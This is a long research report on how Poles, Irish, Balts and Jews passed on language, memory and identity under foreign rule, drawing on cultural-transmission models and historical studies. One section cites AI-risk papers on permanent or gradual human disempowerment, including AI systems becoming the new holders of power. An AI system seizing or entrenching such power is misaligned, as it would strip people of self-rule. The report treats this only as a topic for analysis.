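# How subjugated peoples preserved language, memory and identity, and whether AI control could end such preservation

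## The question and the four peoples

A subjugated people lives under a power it did not choose and cannot remove. Poles, Irish, Balts and Jews all lived that way, some for decades and some for many centuries, and all later regained a state or founded one. This report treats the Balts (Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians) as a single case because they lost and regained their independence together in the twentieth century. Other conquered peoples disappeared, among them the Old Prussians, who lived beside the Lithuanians on the Baltic coast. The Teutonic Knights conquered them in the thirteenth century, and by the early eighteenth nobody spoke their language. Their name passed to a German-speaking kingdom that later helped partition Poland.

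War and diplomacy explain part of the difference. The rest depends on what people went on doing at home, in school, at worship and in print while the authorities worked against them. The first question is what has to survive for a conquered people to govern itself again. The second is whether a government could destroy it by using artificial intelligence (AI) to run schools, filter the media and read private messages. Earlier rulers never had enough inspectors, informers and censors to monitor every home, but a government with software that can read, listen and write would not face that shortage.

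### What a people can lose

A people can lose its language, its memory of the past, its identity or its claim to self-rule and still keep the other three, though discussions of national survival tend to treat them as one thing.

Language is easier to observe than memory or identity because a census can count speakers. Most of the Irish lost their language, but the Irish still founded a state. *Proclamation of Republic and Chronology of Irish History* (Clarke, MacDiarmada and colleagues, 1916) declared Ireland's independence in English, with a single line of Irish at the top.

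Memory means knowledge of what came before the conquest and of the resistance since, including the former state, its laws, the risings and the names of the dead. A ruler can attack memory without attacking the language. In communist Poland, children learned in Polish and the country kept its name, but the regime banned the celebration of 11 November, which marks Poland's return to independence in 1918 (1914-1918-online, *Centenary (Poland)*).

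Identity is people's sense that they belong together and differ from their rulers. It can last even as who counts as a member changes. Poland's national epic, *Pan Tadeusz*, opens with the poet Adam Mickiewicz addressing Lithuania, in Polish, as his homeland. This was natural for him because his family came from the old Polish–Lithuanian state. A century later, Poles and Lithuanians were separate nations with a border dispute.

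The claim to self-rule is a people's belief, stated or private, that it is entitled to govern itself. A people can have a strong identity without holding this belief. The Sorbs of eastern Germany, for example, have a Slavic language, their own schools and a firm sense of being a people, but no sizable movement for a Sorbian state. The claim is also the hardest of the four to observe, because people who hold it under a police state have good reason to hide it. Historians mostly infer it from what people did once the danger had passed.

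Keeping all four would still not be enough to run a country. *Access of higher education and study for Poles* (Bartnicka 2014) traces the rebuilding of Polish universities after 1918 to people who had studied under foreign rule, many of them in clandestine schools or abroad. A people that had lost its engineers and lawyers would start from a much worse position, even if it had kept its songs.

### Poland

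The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of Europe's largest states until its neighbours divided it. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took more than 200,000 square kilometres and 4.5 million people, according to *A Guide to the History of Poland* (Kamiński and Korkuć, 2022). In 1793 Russia and Prussia took more than 300,000 additional square kilometres. An uprising failed in 1794, and the following year the three powers divided what remained, leaving no sovereign Polish state for 123 years.

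Conditions varied over those years. Napoleon's Duchy of Warsaw lasted from 1807 to 1815. The Kingdom of Poland that followed, under the tsar, had limited autonomy and its own army until Russia put down the rising of 1830–31. Another rising failed in 1863–64. Russian and Prussian authorities removed Polish from schools, while Austria gave its share, Galicia, enough autonomy for Polish universities and paramilitary groups to grow. The partitioning powers fought each other in the First World War. By November 1918 Germany and Austria had lost, the tsar's empire had collapsed, and Poland was independent. The new republic had its own problem of subjugation. Minorities made up over 30% of its population, and its forces had defeated a Ukrainian attempt to found a state around Lwów.

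Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland in September 1939. In 1940, according to the Institute of National Remembrance's *Timeline of Polish History*, the Soviets murdered 22,000 Polish military personnel, officials and intellectuals in the Katyn massacre, and the Germans killed intellectuals in the territory they held. After the war, a communist party ruled Poland on Moscow's behalf until 1989. A Polish government-in-exile in London outlasted communist rule and sent the presidential insignia back to Poland in December 1990. The political scientist Małgorzata Alberska reads their return as acknowledging the new republic's continuity with the pre-war one.

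The institute, a Polish state body, also published the guide by Kamiński and Korkuć. In the preface, the institute's president credits Poland's survival to a "gene of freedom passed down between generations". The main dates are not in dispute, but the metaphor is less useful. Nobody inherits a grievance or a grammar biologically, and the question is how each generation acquired them.

### Ireland

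Anglo-Norman lords invaded Ireland in the twelfth century, but the English crown controlled the whole island only after it defeated the Ulster lord Hugh O'Neill. The decisive battle was at Kinsale in December 1601. The chronology that accompanies the proclamation by Clarke and colleagues records that in September 1602 Lord Mountjoy, the crown's governor, broke the stone at Tullahogue on which the O'Neills inaugurated their chiefs. Mountjoy thought the stone important enough to destroy while he was still fighting a war. O'Neill surrendered in 1603 and left for the Continent in 1607.

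The National Army Museum in London describes how Oliver Cromwell's conquest of 1649–53 gave his soldiers and other settlers land confiscated from Catholics. Under the Penal Laws, most of which date from the 1690s or later, a Protestant landowning elite denied Catholics education, property and advancement in government, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Ireland to 1900*. The Act of Union followed the failed rebellion of 1798. The National Archives of Ireland's *Select Chronology 1* dates the Act to 1800, with effect from 1801. It abolished the parliament in Dublin, where Catholics, the large majority of the population, had been unable to sit since the 1690s.

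The Easter Rising of 1916 failed within a week. A guerrilla war from 1919 to 1921 led to a treaty, and in 1922 most of the island became the Irish Free State, a dominion within the British Empire. The state became a republic in 1949. Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom.

This rule lasted 753 years if counted from the first Anglo-Norman landing in 1169, 319 from O'Neill's surrender, or 121 from the Union.

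### Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania

Russia conquered Estonia and part of Latvia from Sweden in 1710, and took the rest of Latvia and nearly all of Lithuania in the partitions of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Lithuania had been a grand duchy and then Poland's partner, but Estonians and Latvians had never had a state in the modern sense. They were mostly peasants working land owned by German-speaking nobles, and their demand for self-rule grew out of a national movement in the nineteenth century. All three countries declared independence in 1918 and kept it for about two decades.

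In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly assigned Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet sphere of influence, and they later added Lithuania. Soviet troops occupied all three countries in June 1940, and the Soviet Union annexed them in August. On 14 June 1941 the Soviet authorities deported about 15,000 people from Latvia alone. Germany occupied the region from 1941 until the Red Army returned in 1944–45. Over the following decades Russian-speaking workers and officials moved in, and by 1989 Latvians made up 52% of Latvia's population, down from about three quarters before the war. Lithuania and Latvia declared the restoration of independence in the spring of 1990, and Estonia completed its restoration in August 1991. The Soviet Union recognised the independence of all three on 6 September 1991.

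### The Jews

In the year 70, during a revolt in Judea, a Roman army destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, the centre of Jewish worship. The date is a conventional starting point, since Judea was already under Roman rule and large Jewish communities already lived in Babylonia and Egypt. After another revolt failed in 135, the Romans barred Jews from Jerusalem. Small communities remained in the land, but most Jews lived elsewhere as minorities under Roman, Persian, Christian and Muslim rulers. These rulers tolerated them, taxed them or expelled them, as England did in 1290 and Spain in 1492.

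For most of that time the hope of return was religious, and many Jews left its fulfilment to God. The first Zionist Congress, held in Basel in 1897, gave it a political organisation. During the First World War, Britain took Palestine from the Ottoman Empire and promised to support a Jewish national home there. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews during the Second World War. David Ben-Gurion declared the State of Israel on 14 May 1948. Some 700,000 Palestinian Arabs fled or lost their homes in the war before and after the declaration, and Palestinians have made their own claim to self-rule since.

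### The cases side by side

A landowner, a peasant and an emigrant from the same people could preserve quite different things. The following is a rough summary of the record for most of each population.

| People and period | Rulers | Length | Language | Memory of the past | Identity | Claim to self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poles, 1795–1918 | Russia, Prussia (later Germany), Austria | 123 years | Kept | Kept | Kept, with changed membership | Kept, with armed risings |
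| Poles, 1939–1989 | Germany and the Soviet Union, then communists dependent on Moscow | 50 years | Kept | Kept, partly in private | Kept | Kept, at home and in exile |
| Irish, 1603–1922 | England, then Britain | 319 years | Mostly lost | Kept, increasingly in English | Kept | Kept, in changing forms |
| Estonians and Latvians, to 1918 | Russian Empire, with German-speaking landowners | 123 to 208 years | Kept | No earlier modern state to remember | Became national in the 19th century | Formed late |
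| Lithuanians, 1795–1918 | Mainly the Russian Empire | 123 years | Kept, mostly by peasants | Kept | Separated from Polish identity | Re-formed as a claim to a Lithuanian state |
| Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians, 1940–1991 | Soviet Union, with a German occupation | 51 years | Kept | Kept, partly in private | Kept | Kept |
| Jews, 70–1948 | Many states and empires | 1,878 years | Hebrew kept for prayer and writing, lost as everyday speech, then revived | Kept | Kept | Kept as a religious hope, political from the late 19th century |

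Language is the only one of the four that any of these peoples lost. The Irish lost theirs for the most part, and the Jews lost theirs as everyday speech. The Irish case suggests that language is dispensable. Identity lasted throughout, though in several cases it changed shape. The claim could lie dormant for a very long time. It could also arise under foreign rule, as it did among Estonians and Latvians, so "preservation" is not quite the right word for what they did before 1918.

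The spans in the table differ in kind as well as length. An Estonian who was twenty at the annexation was seventy-one when independence returned, and she could tell her grandchildren from memory about the republic where she had gone to school. The Baltic peoples had to pass on their language and memory for about two generations, and witnesses were still alive at the end. The Jews had to do so for dozens of generations, and for nearly all of that time no living person had seen what the prayers described. Small losses matter far more over so many generations. A people that lost a tenth of its members in each generation, and gained none, would keep 81% after two generations and less than 0.1% after seventy. The cases also differ in geography, since most Poles, Irish and Balts stayed on their own land while the Jews were minorities almost everywhere.

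All of these peoples also succeeded, so they are a poor guide to the odds of success. Choosing them leaves out peoples who disappeared, such as the Old Prussians. Their histories can still show how they passed on their language, memory and identity, and where that nearly failed. They were also lucky in their rulers. Poland returned when three empires fell within two years, and the Baltic states when the Soviet Union was collapsing. Ireland is a partial exception, because it left Britain soon after Britain had won a world war. Continuity meant that a people was still there to press a claim when the empires weakened, though it did not bring the empires down.

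### Why it matters whether a loss can be undone

Writers on AI risk care about this history because they fear an irreversible loss of self-rule. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and of every realistic means of restoring it. People might remain alive and even prosperous. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, places a civilisation "locked into a terrible form" in the same category as extinction, because either would close off humanity's better futures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such a loss could come slowly, as AI takes over the work that now makes economies, states and cultures depend on people. They observe that even the most abhorrent systems of the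 past relied on people, which gave those people some influence and meant that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A ruler who had machines to do that work might not be limited in this way.

These papers are about humanity as a whole, often with AI systems as the new holders of power. A conquered people faces a narrower threat, that other humans will use AI to rule them. The same standard of proof applies to both. Writing about the collapse of civilisation, Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that a claim of permanence needs evidence of why no way back remains. An observer in 1890 could have cited 95 years without a Polish state and more than 1,800 without a Jewish one, and would have been wrong to call either loss final.

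## How a culture passes from one generation to the next

In every generation some children grow up without their parents' language or loyalties. A culture's survival depends on how many such children there are and whom they meet outside the home. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman wrote a simple model of this process in 1981. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2010), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, survey that model and their own extension of it, in which parents decide how hard to teach. The models are crude, but they separate teaching in the home from the company children keep outside it, and a ruler can attack either.

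### Children who copy a parent or somebody else

Suppose a population has two versions of a cultural trait, a and b, such as two languages or two national identities. Each parent has one child and passes on their own version with probability t. This is home transmission, which the literature calls vertical. If the parent fails, the child copies a random member of the population. This is outside transmission, which the literature calls oblique when the child copies an adult and horizontal when the child copies a peer.

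Write q for the share of people with trait a, and ta and tb for the success rates of the two kinds of parent. A child of an a parent ends up with a with probability ta + (1 − ta)q, since a child who does not learn the trait at home may still pick it up elsewhere. A child of a b parent picks up a with probability (1 − tb)q. Combining the two groups gives the rate at which the share of a changes:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(ta − tb)

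If half the population has each trait, and parents with trait a succeed in passing it on 90% of the time against 80% for parents with trait b, a gains about 2.5 percentage points in a generation. The gain shrinks when either trait is rare, but it stays positive. If the success rates stay fixed, the trait with the higher rate eventually takes over the entire population, however small its advantage and however few people had it at the start. Two cultures can then coexist indefinitely only if their parents are equally successful.

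Bisin and Verdier point to the Basques, the Quebecois and the Jews of the diaspora as peoples who stayed attached to their cultures inside states that did not recognise them.

The people a child meets outside the home are also rarely a random sample. A ruler who appoints the teachers and licenses the newspapers can make sure that few of them carry the trait. If s is the chance that an outside role model carries the trait, the share of children who keep it in each generation is t + (1 − t)s.

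To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose parents pass the trait on to 70% of their children (t = 0.7). With no outside support (s = 0), about 17% of the people still have the trait after five generations, which is roughly how long Poland was partitioned. With s = 0.5, 85% of children keep the trait in each generation, and about 44% of the people have it after five. Parents without outside support would have to raise their success rate from 70% to 85% to get the same result.

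### Parents who choose how hard to teach

In work published in 2000 and 2001, Bisin and Verdier changed the model to let parents respond. They assume parents love their children but judge the children's lives by their own values. Religious parents, for example, want their child to prosper but would regret it if the child had to become secular to do so. V is how much a parent minds losing the trait. Teaching takes time and money, and in the simplest version it costs t²/2, so each further gain in success costs more than the last.

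Extra effort is wasted on a child who would have picked up the trait anyway. For an a parent, the chance that an outsider would have taught the child the other trait is 1 − q, so the benefit of a little more success at home is (1 − q)V. The parent stops where this equals the cost of a little more success, which is t. Hence:

t = (1 − q)V

Parents work harder when their culture is rarer. This is cultural substitution, the tendency of parents to teach their culture harder when the surrounding society teaches it less. Parents with trait b follow the same rule, and since the share of people unlike them is q, their success rate is qVb. The population stops changing when the two rates are equal, at

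q* = Va/(Va + Vb)

Any mixed population moves towards this balance, and neither culture disappears.

A ruler can make home teaching harder by fining private tutors or taking children away to boarding schools. A later section describes such pressure on Tibetan homes. Suppose the ruler multiplies the cost of teaching by k, but only for parents in culture a. Those parents then choose t = (1 − q)Va/k, and the balance moves to q* = (Va/k)/(Va/k + Vb). If Va = 0.6 and Vb = 0.2, culture a has 75% of the population at k = 1, 50% at k = 3 and 33% at k = 6. Even at k = 60 it keeps about 5%.

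A conquered people should not rely on this balance. At 33%, only 38% of the children of a parents keep the trait, and the a culture holds its share because children of b parents take it up in numbers equal to those who lose it. Conquered peoples seldom recruit their rulers' children on that scale. Without recruits, the a share falls in every generation unless a parents always pass on the trait or have larger families than b parents.

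In the formula, parents in the dominant culture also teach their trait, b, less as it spreads. When nearly everyone has it, they hardly bother, which lets the minority recover. A ministry of education has no reason to do the same. If the state held tb at 15%, its value at the original balance, instead of letting it fall, any k of 4 or more would drive the a culture to zero.

Cultural substitution is itself an assumption, and Bisin and Verdier give an example in which it fails. In "It takes a village", home teaching works only if the child also meets an outsider who has the same trait. Otherwise the child copies someone at random. Parents in a small minority then get little for their effort and make less of it, and a culture below a certain share of the population dies out. With the same illustrative values, that threshold is 25% at k = 1 and 67% at k = 6. A people with 60% of the population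 would grow in the first case and vanish in the second. Everyday speech is probably closer to the village than private belief is, because a child needs someone to talk to. (The section on Irish and Hebrew comes to a model made for competing languages.)

### The ban on German in American schools

The United States provides an unusually good test of how parents respond when a state removes their language from school. In 1900 German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the population and ran a large network of German-language church schools. In Minnesota alone, the 1917 educational census counted 308 parochial schools, more than two thirds of which used both German and English. After the country entered the First World War, 23 states banned foreign languages in elementary schools, as the medium of instruction or as a subject (Fouka 2016, *Backlash*). Indiana and Ohio passed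 laws in 1919 that specifically named German. The Supreme Court struck down such laws for private schools in 1923.

Fouka compared men who lived in 1920 on either side of the borders that Indiana and Ohio share with Michigan and Kentucky, where no such law applied. All were born in the United States between 1880 and 1916 to German parents. Some were young enough to be in school under the ban, and the others had already left. If the younger men differ from the older ones by more in Indiana and Ohio than across the border, the ban is a likely cause. Fouka traced 14,593 of the 30,987 men in her 1920 census sample to the 1930 or 1940 census. For military service, she used the army's Second World War enlistment records.

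The ban seems to have strengthened these men's German identity. Those who were of school age during the ban were about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the army, in a group where only 13% volunteered. They gave their children more distinctively German names, a difference Fouka compares to choosing Adelbert over Ted. They were also 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group.

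The marriage figure is the weakest of the three. It has the opposite sign unless Fouka adjusts for the number of possible German partners in each state. It was also less robust than the others when she randomly assigned the laws to states and age groups 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a result. The economist Patrick Warren, in *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, puts the marriage effect at only about one percentage point on a base of 40%. The published version, *Backlash* (Fouka 2020), still reports all three effects in the same direction.

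Several details fit cultural substitution. The effect on names was stronger in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population, as expected if parents there could rely less on neighbours and playmates to pass on the culture. It was also stronger where there were more Lutherans, whose churches were the most committed to German schooling. Sons of a German father and a non-German mother did not give their children more German names, although they too volunteered less. The ban did not reduce the time affected children spent in school, so poor education is an unlikely explanation.

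Sunday schooling offers more direct evidence. *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) compares schools, teachers, pupils and Sunday-school pupils in 1916 and 1921, in places with and without a language law. Sunday schooling rose under the laws, and Fouka takes this as a sign that parents were replacing what the weekday school no longer provided.

Replacement alone would not usually produce a backlash. In the basic model, a parent with V = 0.6 who expects half of the outside role models to share the trait chooses t = 0.3, and the child keeps the trait with probability 65%. If a school law cuts that share to a fifth, the parent raises t to 0.48 and the probability falls to 58%. If the parent had kept t at 0.3, it would have fallen to 44%. The extra effort makes up most of the loss, but not all. Fouka adds the influence of like-minded friends,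 who reward one another for resisting, to explain why the sons ended up more German than they would have been without the ban.

The ban also left families a great deal of room, since it covered only elementary schools and lasted four years. The governor of Iowa, who wanted English spoken on trains and on the telephone, told people who could not speak it to worship at home. In terms of the model, the states lowered s and left k more or less alone. Even so, most of the church schools never resumed teaching in German after 1923, though the sons kept a German identity and passed on German names. The Irish went through something similar over a much longer period.

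### Other schools, other results

*Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?* (Lleras-Muney and Shertzer, 2015) examined English-only schooling laws across the United States and their effects on immigrant children of all origins. It found that the laws moderately improved literacy among some foreign-born children, mainly those who lived in cities or whose parents were not fluent in English. But the laws had no effect on the children's later work or on measures of social integration, according to data from the 1940 census and wartime enlistment records. The American Economic Association says politicians had wanted English-only schooling to break immigrants' loyalty to their old countries and keep out ideas such as Bolshevism. Warren interprets the results as showing that the children were becoming American quickly without the laws.

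The two findings are compatible. An average over all immigrants can hide a backlash in one group, and Fouka herself finds no clear effect when she pools families with two German parents and mixed families. The law widened the gap between these two kinds of family. For a subjugated people, that divergence matters more than the average, because a committed minority can keep a culture going after most families have given it up.

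A newer study finds a backlash in a different country but casts some doubt on the role of parents. From 1889 the Swedish state paid for schools in Tornedalen, a Finnish-speaking region on the border with Finland, on condition that they taught only in Swedish. Sandström (2026), in *Education, Language, and Identity*, compared people who were aged 4 to 12 when such a school opened within five kilometres with people who were too old for it, and with people in similar villages further away. Those exposed to the schools later gave their own children names that scored lower on an index of how Swedish a name is, by about 6% of the average score. Men account for most of this difference, and men were also the ones whose school attendance rose.

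The villages around the schools turned towards Swedish names, whereas resistance organised by parents or neighbours should have turned them away as well. Sandström therefore concludes that the pupils themselves were reacting to what happened to them in class. Resistance from parents, as in the German case, would give a ruler a reason to control the home, but resistance from pupils would be a reason to make school less humiliating. The language again fared worse than the identity. People on the Swedish side now mainly speak Swedish, and some speak Finnish as a second language.

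School policy did assimilate people in nineteenth-century France. At the time of the Revolution, only about one person in ten there spoke French. A law of 1833 required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to open a boys' primary school within six years, and the number of schools nearly doubled in a decade, according to a master's thesis by Etienne Comperat. Researchers can use this cut-off to compare villages just above it with villages just below, which should otherwise be much alike. Blanc (2026) makes this kind of comparison in *The Making of France* and finds that state schooling spread a common language, most effectively where there were educated elites and where people wanted schooling. Parents who want their children to learn French do not try to offset its use in school, so V was low for many of these families.

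Catalonia used to be the other standard example of success. Its schools taught in Spanish until 1983, when a reform made them bilingual. Using a 2001 survey, *Education, language and identity* (Clots-Figueras and Masella) found that each year of compulsory schooling under the reform made people over two percentage points more likely to feel at least as Catalan as Spanish. *Bilingual Education and Identity* (Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2025) re-examined that result, adding surveys from 2014 to 2020, and found it weak. In the original data, 87% of respondents already met that definition of feeling Catalan, and the effect drops to almost nothing under a simpler adjustment for age. In the newer surveys, ten years under the reform lowered the chance of feeling "only Catalan" by 5 percentage points, from 38%, and the whole fall came from people with Spanish-speaking or non-Catalan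 backgrounds. Catalonia now looks more like a null result, or a mild backlash by Spanish speakers, than a case of assimilation.

Caminal and colleagues cite work by Francesco Cinnirella and Ruth Schueler on Prussia between 1886 and 1911, when the central government spent more on schools to make the population more German. Support for nationalist parties rose overall, but the spending strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority.

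Fouka suggests that assimilation through school succeeds more often when a minority can attain the majority's identity, when adopting it brings benefits, and when the state enforces its rules strictly. France met the first two conditions. Strict enforcement is the only one a ruler can impose without the consent of the ruled, and the American case provides little evidence about its effects because the courts intervened so soon.

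Resistance can also leave people worse off. The men in Fouka's study may have earned about 12% less because of the ban, though the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. *Once Welcomed, Then Scapegoated* (Schuabb, 2025) finds that immigrants in Brazil who were of school age during an assimilation campaign got less education over their lifetimes, and that the harm extended to the next generation.

### What the models leave out

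In the basic models every parent has exactly one child, and nobody is killed, deported or born abroad. A culture can decline only through what children learn, so the models' equations cannot describe killings such as the Katyn massacre. Such killings also do more harm than one would expect from the number of deaths, because the victims include people from whom many other families' children would have learned.

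Migration can change the balance just as quickly. The Latvian share of Latvia's population fell under Soviet rule partly because non-Latvians moved in. Even if Latvian parents had taught their children as before, the share would still have dropped, and those children would have been less likely to meet Latvian speakers at work or in the street.

For a history of this kind, the basic model's most serious omission is institutions. It assumes that the outsider whom a child copies is one random person with no more influence than any other. But a teacher reaches a whole class, a newspaper reaches a whole town, and a ruler can replace either of them in a day. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, describe newer versions in which some people have more connections than others and in which culture and institutions affect each other.

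The equation also leaves out books. In it, a trait that nobody has can never return, since dq/dt is zero when q is zero. But Hebrew came back as a first language because people had gone on reading and writing it.

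## What families passed on under censorship and terror

In the formal models, teaching a child at home takes a parent's time and money. Under Stalin, a parent could also be imprisoned for it, because the child might repeat in class what she had heard at dinner. Parents had to decide what to tell their children and at what age. The families of the men shot in the Katyn massacre of 1940 faced that decision for half a century, while the authorities blamed the Germans.

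### Katyn at home

The Soviet secret police, the NKVD, killed the prisoners at several sites and hid the bodies. Germany later occupied the area and announced in April 1943 that it had found graves in the Katyn forest. In 1944 a Soviet commission claimed to have proof that the Germans were guilty. All official discourse in post-war Poland had to follow that version, according to *The agency of genocide victims in the lives of their relatives* (Krupa-Ławrynowicz and Latocha, 2025). *O prawdę i pamięć… Sprawa Katynia w działalności opozycji w PRL* (Krężołek) describes open propaganda in the Stalin years, a preference for silence after 1956, and later a censors' rule against any attempt to hold the Soviet Union responsible. Moscow admitted the crime on 13 April 1990 (Bębnowski and Musiał, 2020, *The Katyń Massacre*).

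Relatives of men missing since 1939 could ask a court to declare them dead. For Katyn victims, the courts followed the official version and set the year of death at 1941 or later, and the authorities pressed families to use those dates too, according to *Mojego ojca zamorodwano w 1940 r* ("My father was murdered in 1940"), a page by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN). German troops did not reach Katyn until the summer of 1941, so a mother who told her children that their father had died there in 1940 was also telling them that the Soviets had killed him.

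Polish families recorded the Katyn dead more openly on gravestones as the danger eased. During the German occupation, they could still place death notices in the German-run Polish press. IPN's *The Katyn Massacre* reports that the communist censors ended this, and that relatives then remembered the dead only among people they trusted. They added the missing man's name to the family tombstone, although his body lay elsewhere. After the Stalinist terror, some inscriptions became more explicit, with phrases such as "died in the East" or "killed in Katyn". Poles visit their family graves on All Saints' Day, so even a bare name gave children a reason to ask about him once a year. Many inscriptions gave the wrong place because families did not know of the other execution sites and assumed that their relative had died at Katyn.

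Families also preserved memory through keepsakes. When a prisoner's letters from a camp stopped in early 1940, the last one was evidence as well as a memento. Łagojda (2019), in *Pamięć archiwów rodzinnych. Jakie tajemnice skrywają dokumenty rodzin katyńskich?*, reconstructs the lives of Katyn families largely from what they kept at home.

Some children had memories of their own. Jadwiga Krzyształowicz was about four when two officers came at night for her father, Major Henryk Narożański, and gave him 15 minutes to pack. When her mother heard that officers' wives and children were being sent to Siberia, she hid her two daughters separately. A village family kept Jadwiga in a storeroom. She was so young that her detailed story probably owes something to her mother's retelling. According to Gość Niedzielny's *Trzy pokolenia pamięci* ("Three Generations of Memory"), Narożański's daughter, granddaughter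 and great-granddaughter now keep his memory.

IPN's *The Katyn Wound* credits the survival of the memory largely to the victims' families. But Kurczab (2021) finds from court records that relatives made up only a small percentage of those punished for telling the truth about Katyn, contrary to what historians had believed. Such convictions were most common in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The families may have been more careful than other people. Still, the convictions show that many Poles with no relative among the dead knew the truth and repeated it, so a child whose mother said nothing could still hear it from someone else.

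The interviews have a different weakness, which is that they leave out the grandchildren who never learned that they had a Katyn victim in the family. Krupa-Ławrynowicz and Latocha draw on conversations with 60 relatives who wanted to take part, and Łagojda, in *Pamięć o ojcu. Refleksje z rozmów z rodzinami katyńskimi. Rekonesans badawczy*, uses 12 biographical interviews. Most accounts of the widows come from their children, and Krupa-Ławrynowicz and Latocha find the same plot in them: a safe childhood, a happy marriage, the war, life under the lie, and mourning once the truth came out. Andrzej Wajda's film *Katyn* (2007) helped fix the public image of the widow. Interviews recorded since then are good evidence that families kept the main fact, but weaker evidence of what a mother told her son in 1955.

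### Stories from Siberia

In March 1949 the Soviet authorities deported more than 90,000 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, most of them women, children and the elderly. Survivors began to return after Stalin's death, and many said little about where they had been. The anthropologist Vieda Skultans went to Latvia in the early 1990s to study nervous exhaustion and found that people wanted to tell her about deportation and loss. In *The Testimony of Lives* (1998) she shows that they often modelled these stories on folk tales and on the Latvian literature they knew from school. A generation schooled only on Soviet texts would have had fewer ways to describe the same losses.

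Skultans, too, heard from people who had survived, returned and wanted to talk.

### Where the family fails

Families most commonly fail to pass on their past because parents say nothing about it, often out of love. Their silence protects a child from making a careless remark, but it leaves her with only the school's version. Parents can instead wait until she is able to keep a secret, but by then she may have spent years learning the official account from teachers she likes. Even if nobody tells her anything, she may notice that the adults change the subject whenever somebody mentions her grandfather. She then knows that there is a secret, but has to find out elsewhere what it is.

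Informers gave families another reason to keep quiet. Soviet schools held up Pavlik Morozov, a village boy who in the official legend denounced his own father, as a model for children. This could silence parents even if few children followed his example. A father who could be sent to a camp had good reason to say nothing in front of his son, even if he thought the boy was unlikely to talk.

Orphaned children could be left with no one to tell them about their parents. The NKVD deported many relatives of the Katyn victims deep into the Soviet Union and put them to forced labour. IPN's *Los rodzin ofiar Katynia* describes this as breaking up the "carriers of memory", many of whom never came home. A child who had lost her father could still hear about him from her mother, but if the mother also died in exile, the child might grow up in an institution where nobody had known either parent.

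Mixed marriage is gentler and less predictable. In the Soviet Union, the child of a Latvian and a Russian had to choose one parent's nationality at sixteen for the internal passport. Suppose two Latvians each marry a Russian and each couple has two children. The number of Latvians holds steady if two of the four children choose Latvian, and grows if three do. The outcome depends on how the children value each nationality, which a ruler can influence through jobs and university places without interfering in family life.

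### Crimean Tatars after the deportation

Family stories cannot show how often such failures happened. For that, researchers need families with different histories and a way to compare them.

In May 1944 the Soviet authorities deported the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim people of about 200,000, mainly to Central Asia. Estimates of the share who died of hunger and disease in the first years of exile range from 27% to 46%. The survivors could not return to Crimea until 1989. In 2014 the political scientists Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed Crimean Tatar deportees, their children and their grandchildren. They interviewed members of the same families, which let them link what a grandparent had suffered to what a grandchild believed.

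Their comparison relies on chance having determined which families lost more relatives. The deportation took almost everybody, and disease and starvation killed people regardless of their politics. Families that lost more relatives should therefore have started out much like families that lost fewer, so differences between their grandchildren likely come from the losses. Grandchildren from families that had suffered more identified more strongly with Crimean Tatars as a group, supported the Crimean Tatar political leadership more, were more hostile to Russia and took more part in politics, but they were no more religiously radical. According to Lupu, families pass on an identity as victims, sometimes by talking directly about what happened, and this identity shapes how descendants vote and respond to events.

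The result covers several things a people can lose, including memory, identity and support for its own leaders. It is also stronger evidence than the Katyn interviews, because the families varied in how much they had lost. But the survey could not include families that had died out, or people who had stayed in Central Asia and stopped thinking of themselves as Crimean Tatars. If heavy losses drove some families out of the community, the survey overstates how much suffering strengthens identity. All the families also belonged to a people that had gone through exile together, so grandchildren could have learned a good deal from deportees outside their own families.

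### Famine and the threat of punishment

More than three million people, about a tenth of the population, died in the famine of 1932–34 in Soviet Ukraine. When the harvest failed, officials confiscated food, cut villages off from supplies and stopped peasants from leaving to look for something to eat. The famine then became a taboo subject. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) followed 386 districts over eight decades to see how the famine affected their later politics.

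The districts that suffered most might already have been the most hostile to Moscow, and Moscow might have punished them for it. To isolate the effect of the deaths themselves, Rozenas and Zhukov used the weather of 1931 and 1932, which did not depend on anyone's politics. Places where unusual heat, cold or rain did more damage to the harvest missed their grain quotas, drew harsher punishment and had more deaths. As a check, similar weather did not produce the same political pattern in western Ukraine, which was outside the Soviet Union until 1939 and escaped the famine.

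The table gives their estimates of how much doubling a district's famine death rate changed later opposition to Moscow. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much districts usually differ from one another.

| Period | Sign of opposition | Threat of Soviet or Russian punishment | Effect on opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Few bases of pro-Soviet partisans | Mostly weak, under German occupation | +0.77 |
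| 1946–58 | Votes against the single official candidate | Strong | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties and candidates | Weak | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protests against President Yanukovych's government | Weak | +0.50 |

The same districts hit hard by the famine looked especially loyal after the war and especially disloyal once the danger had passed. Their behavior could also change quickly. Early in the war they resisted the partisans more than other districts did, but by 1944, with the Red Army returning, they resisted less. The famine's effect on protest peaked in the winter of 1989–90, after the share of protests that led to arrests had fallen from 14% in August to 2% in January.

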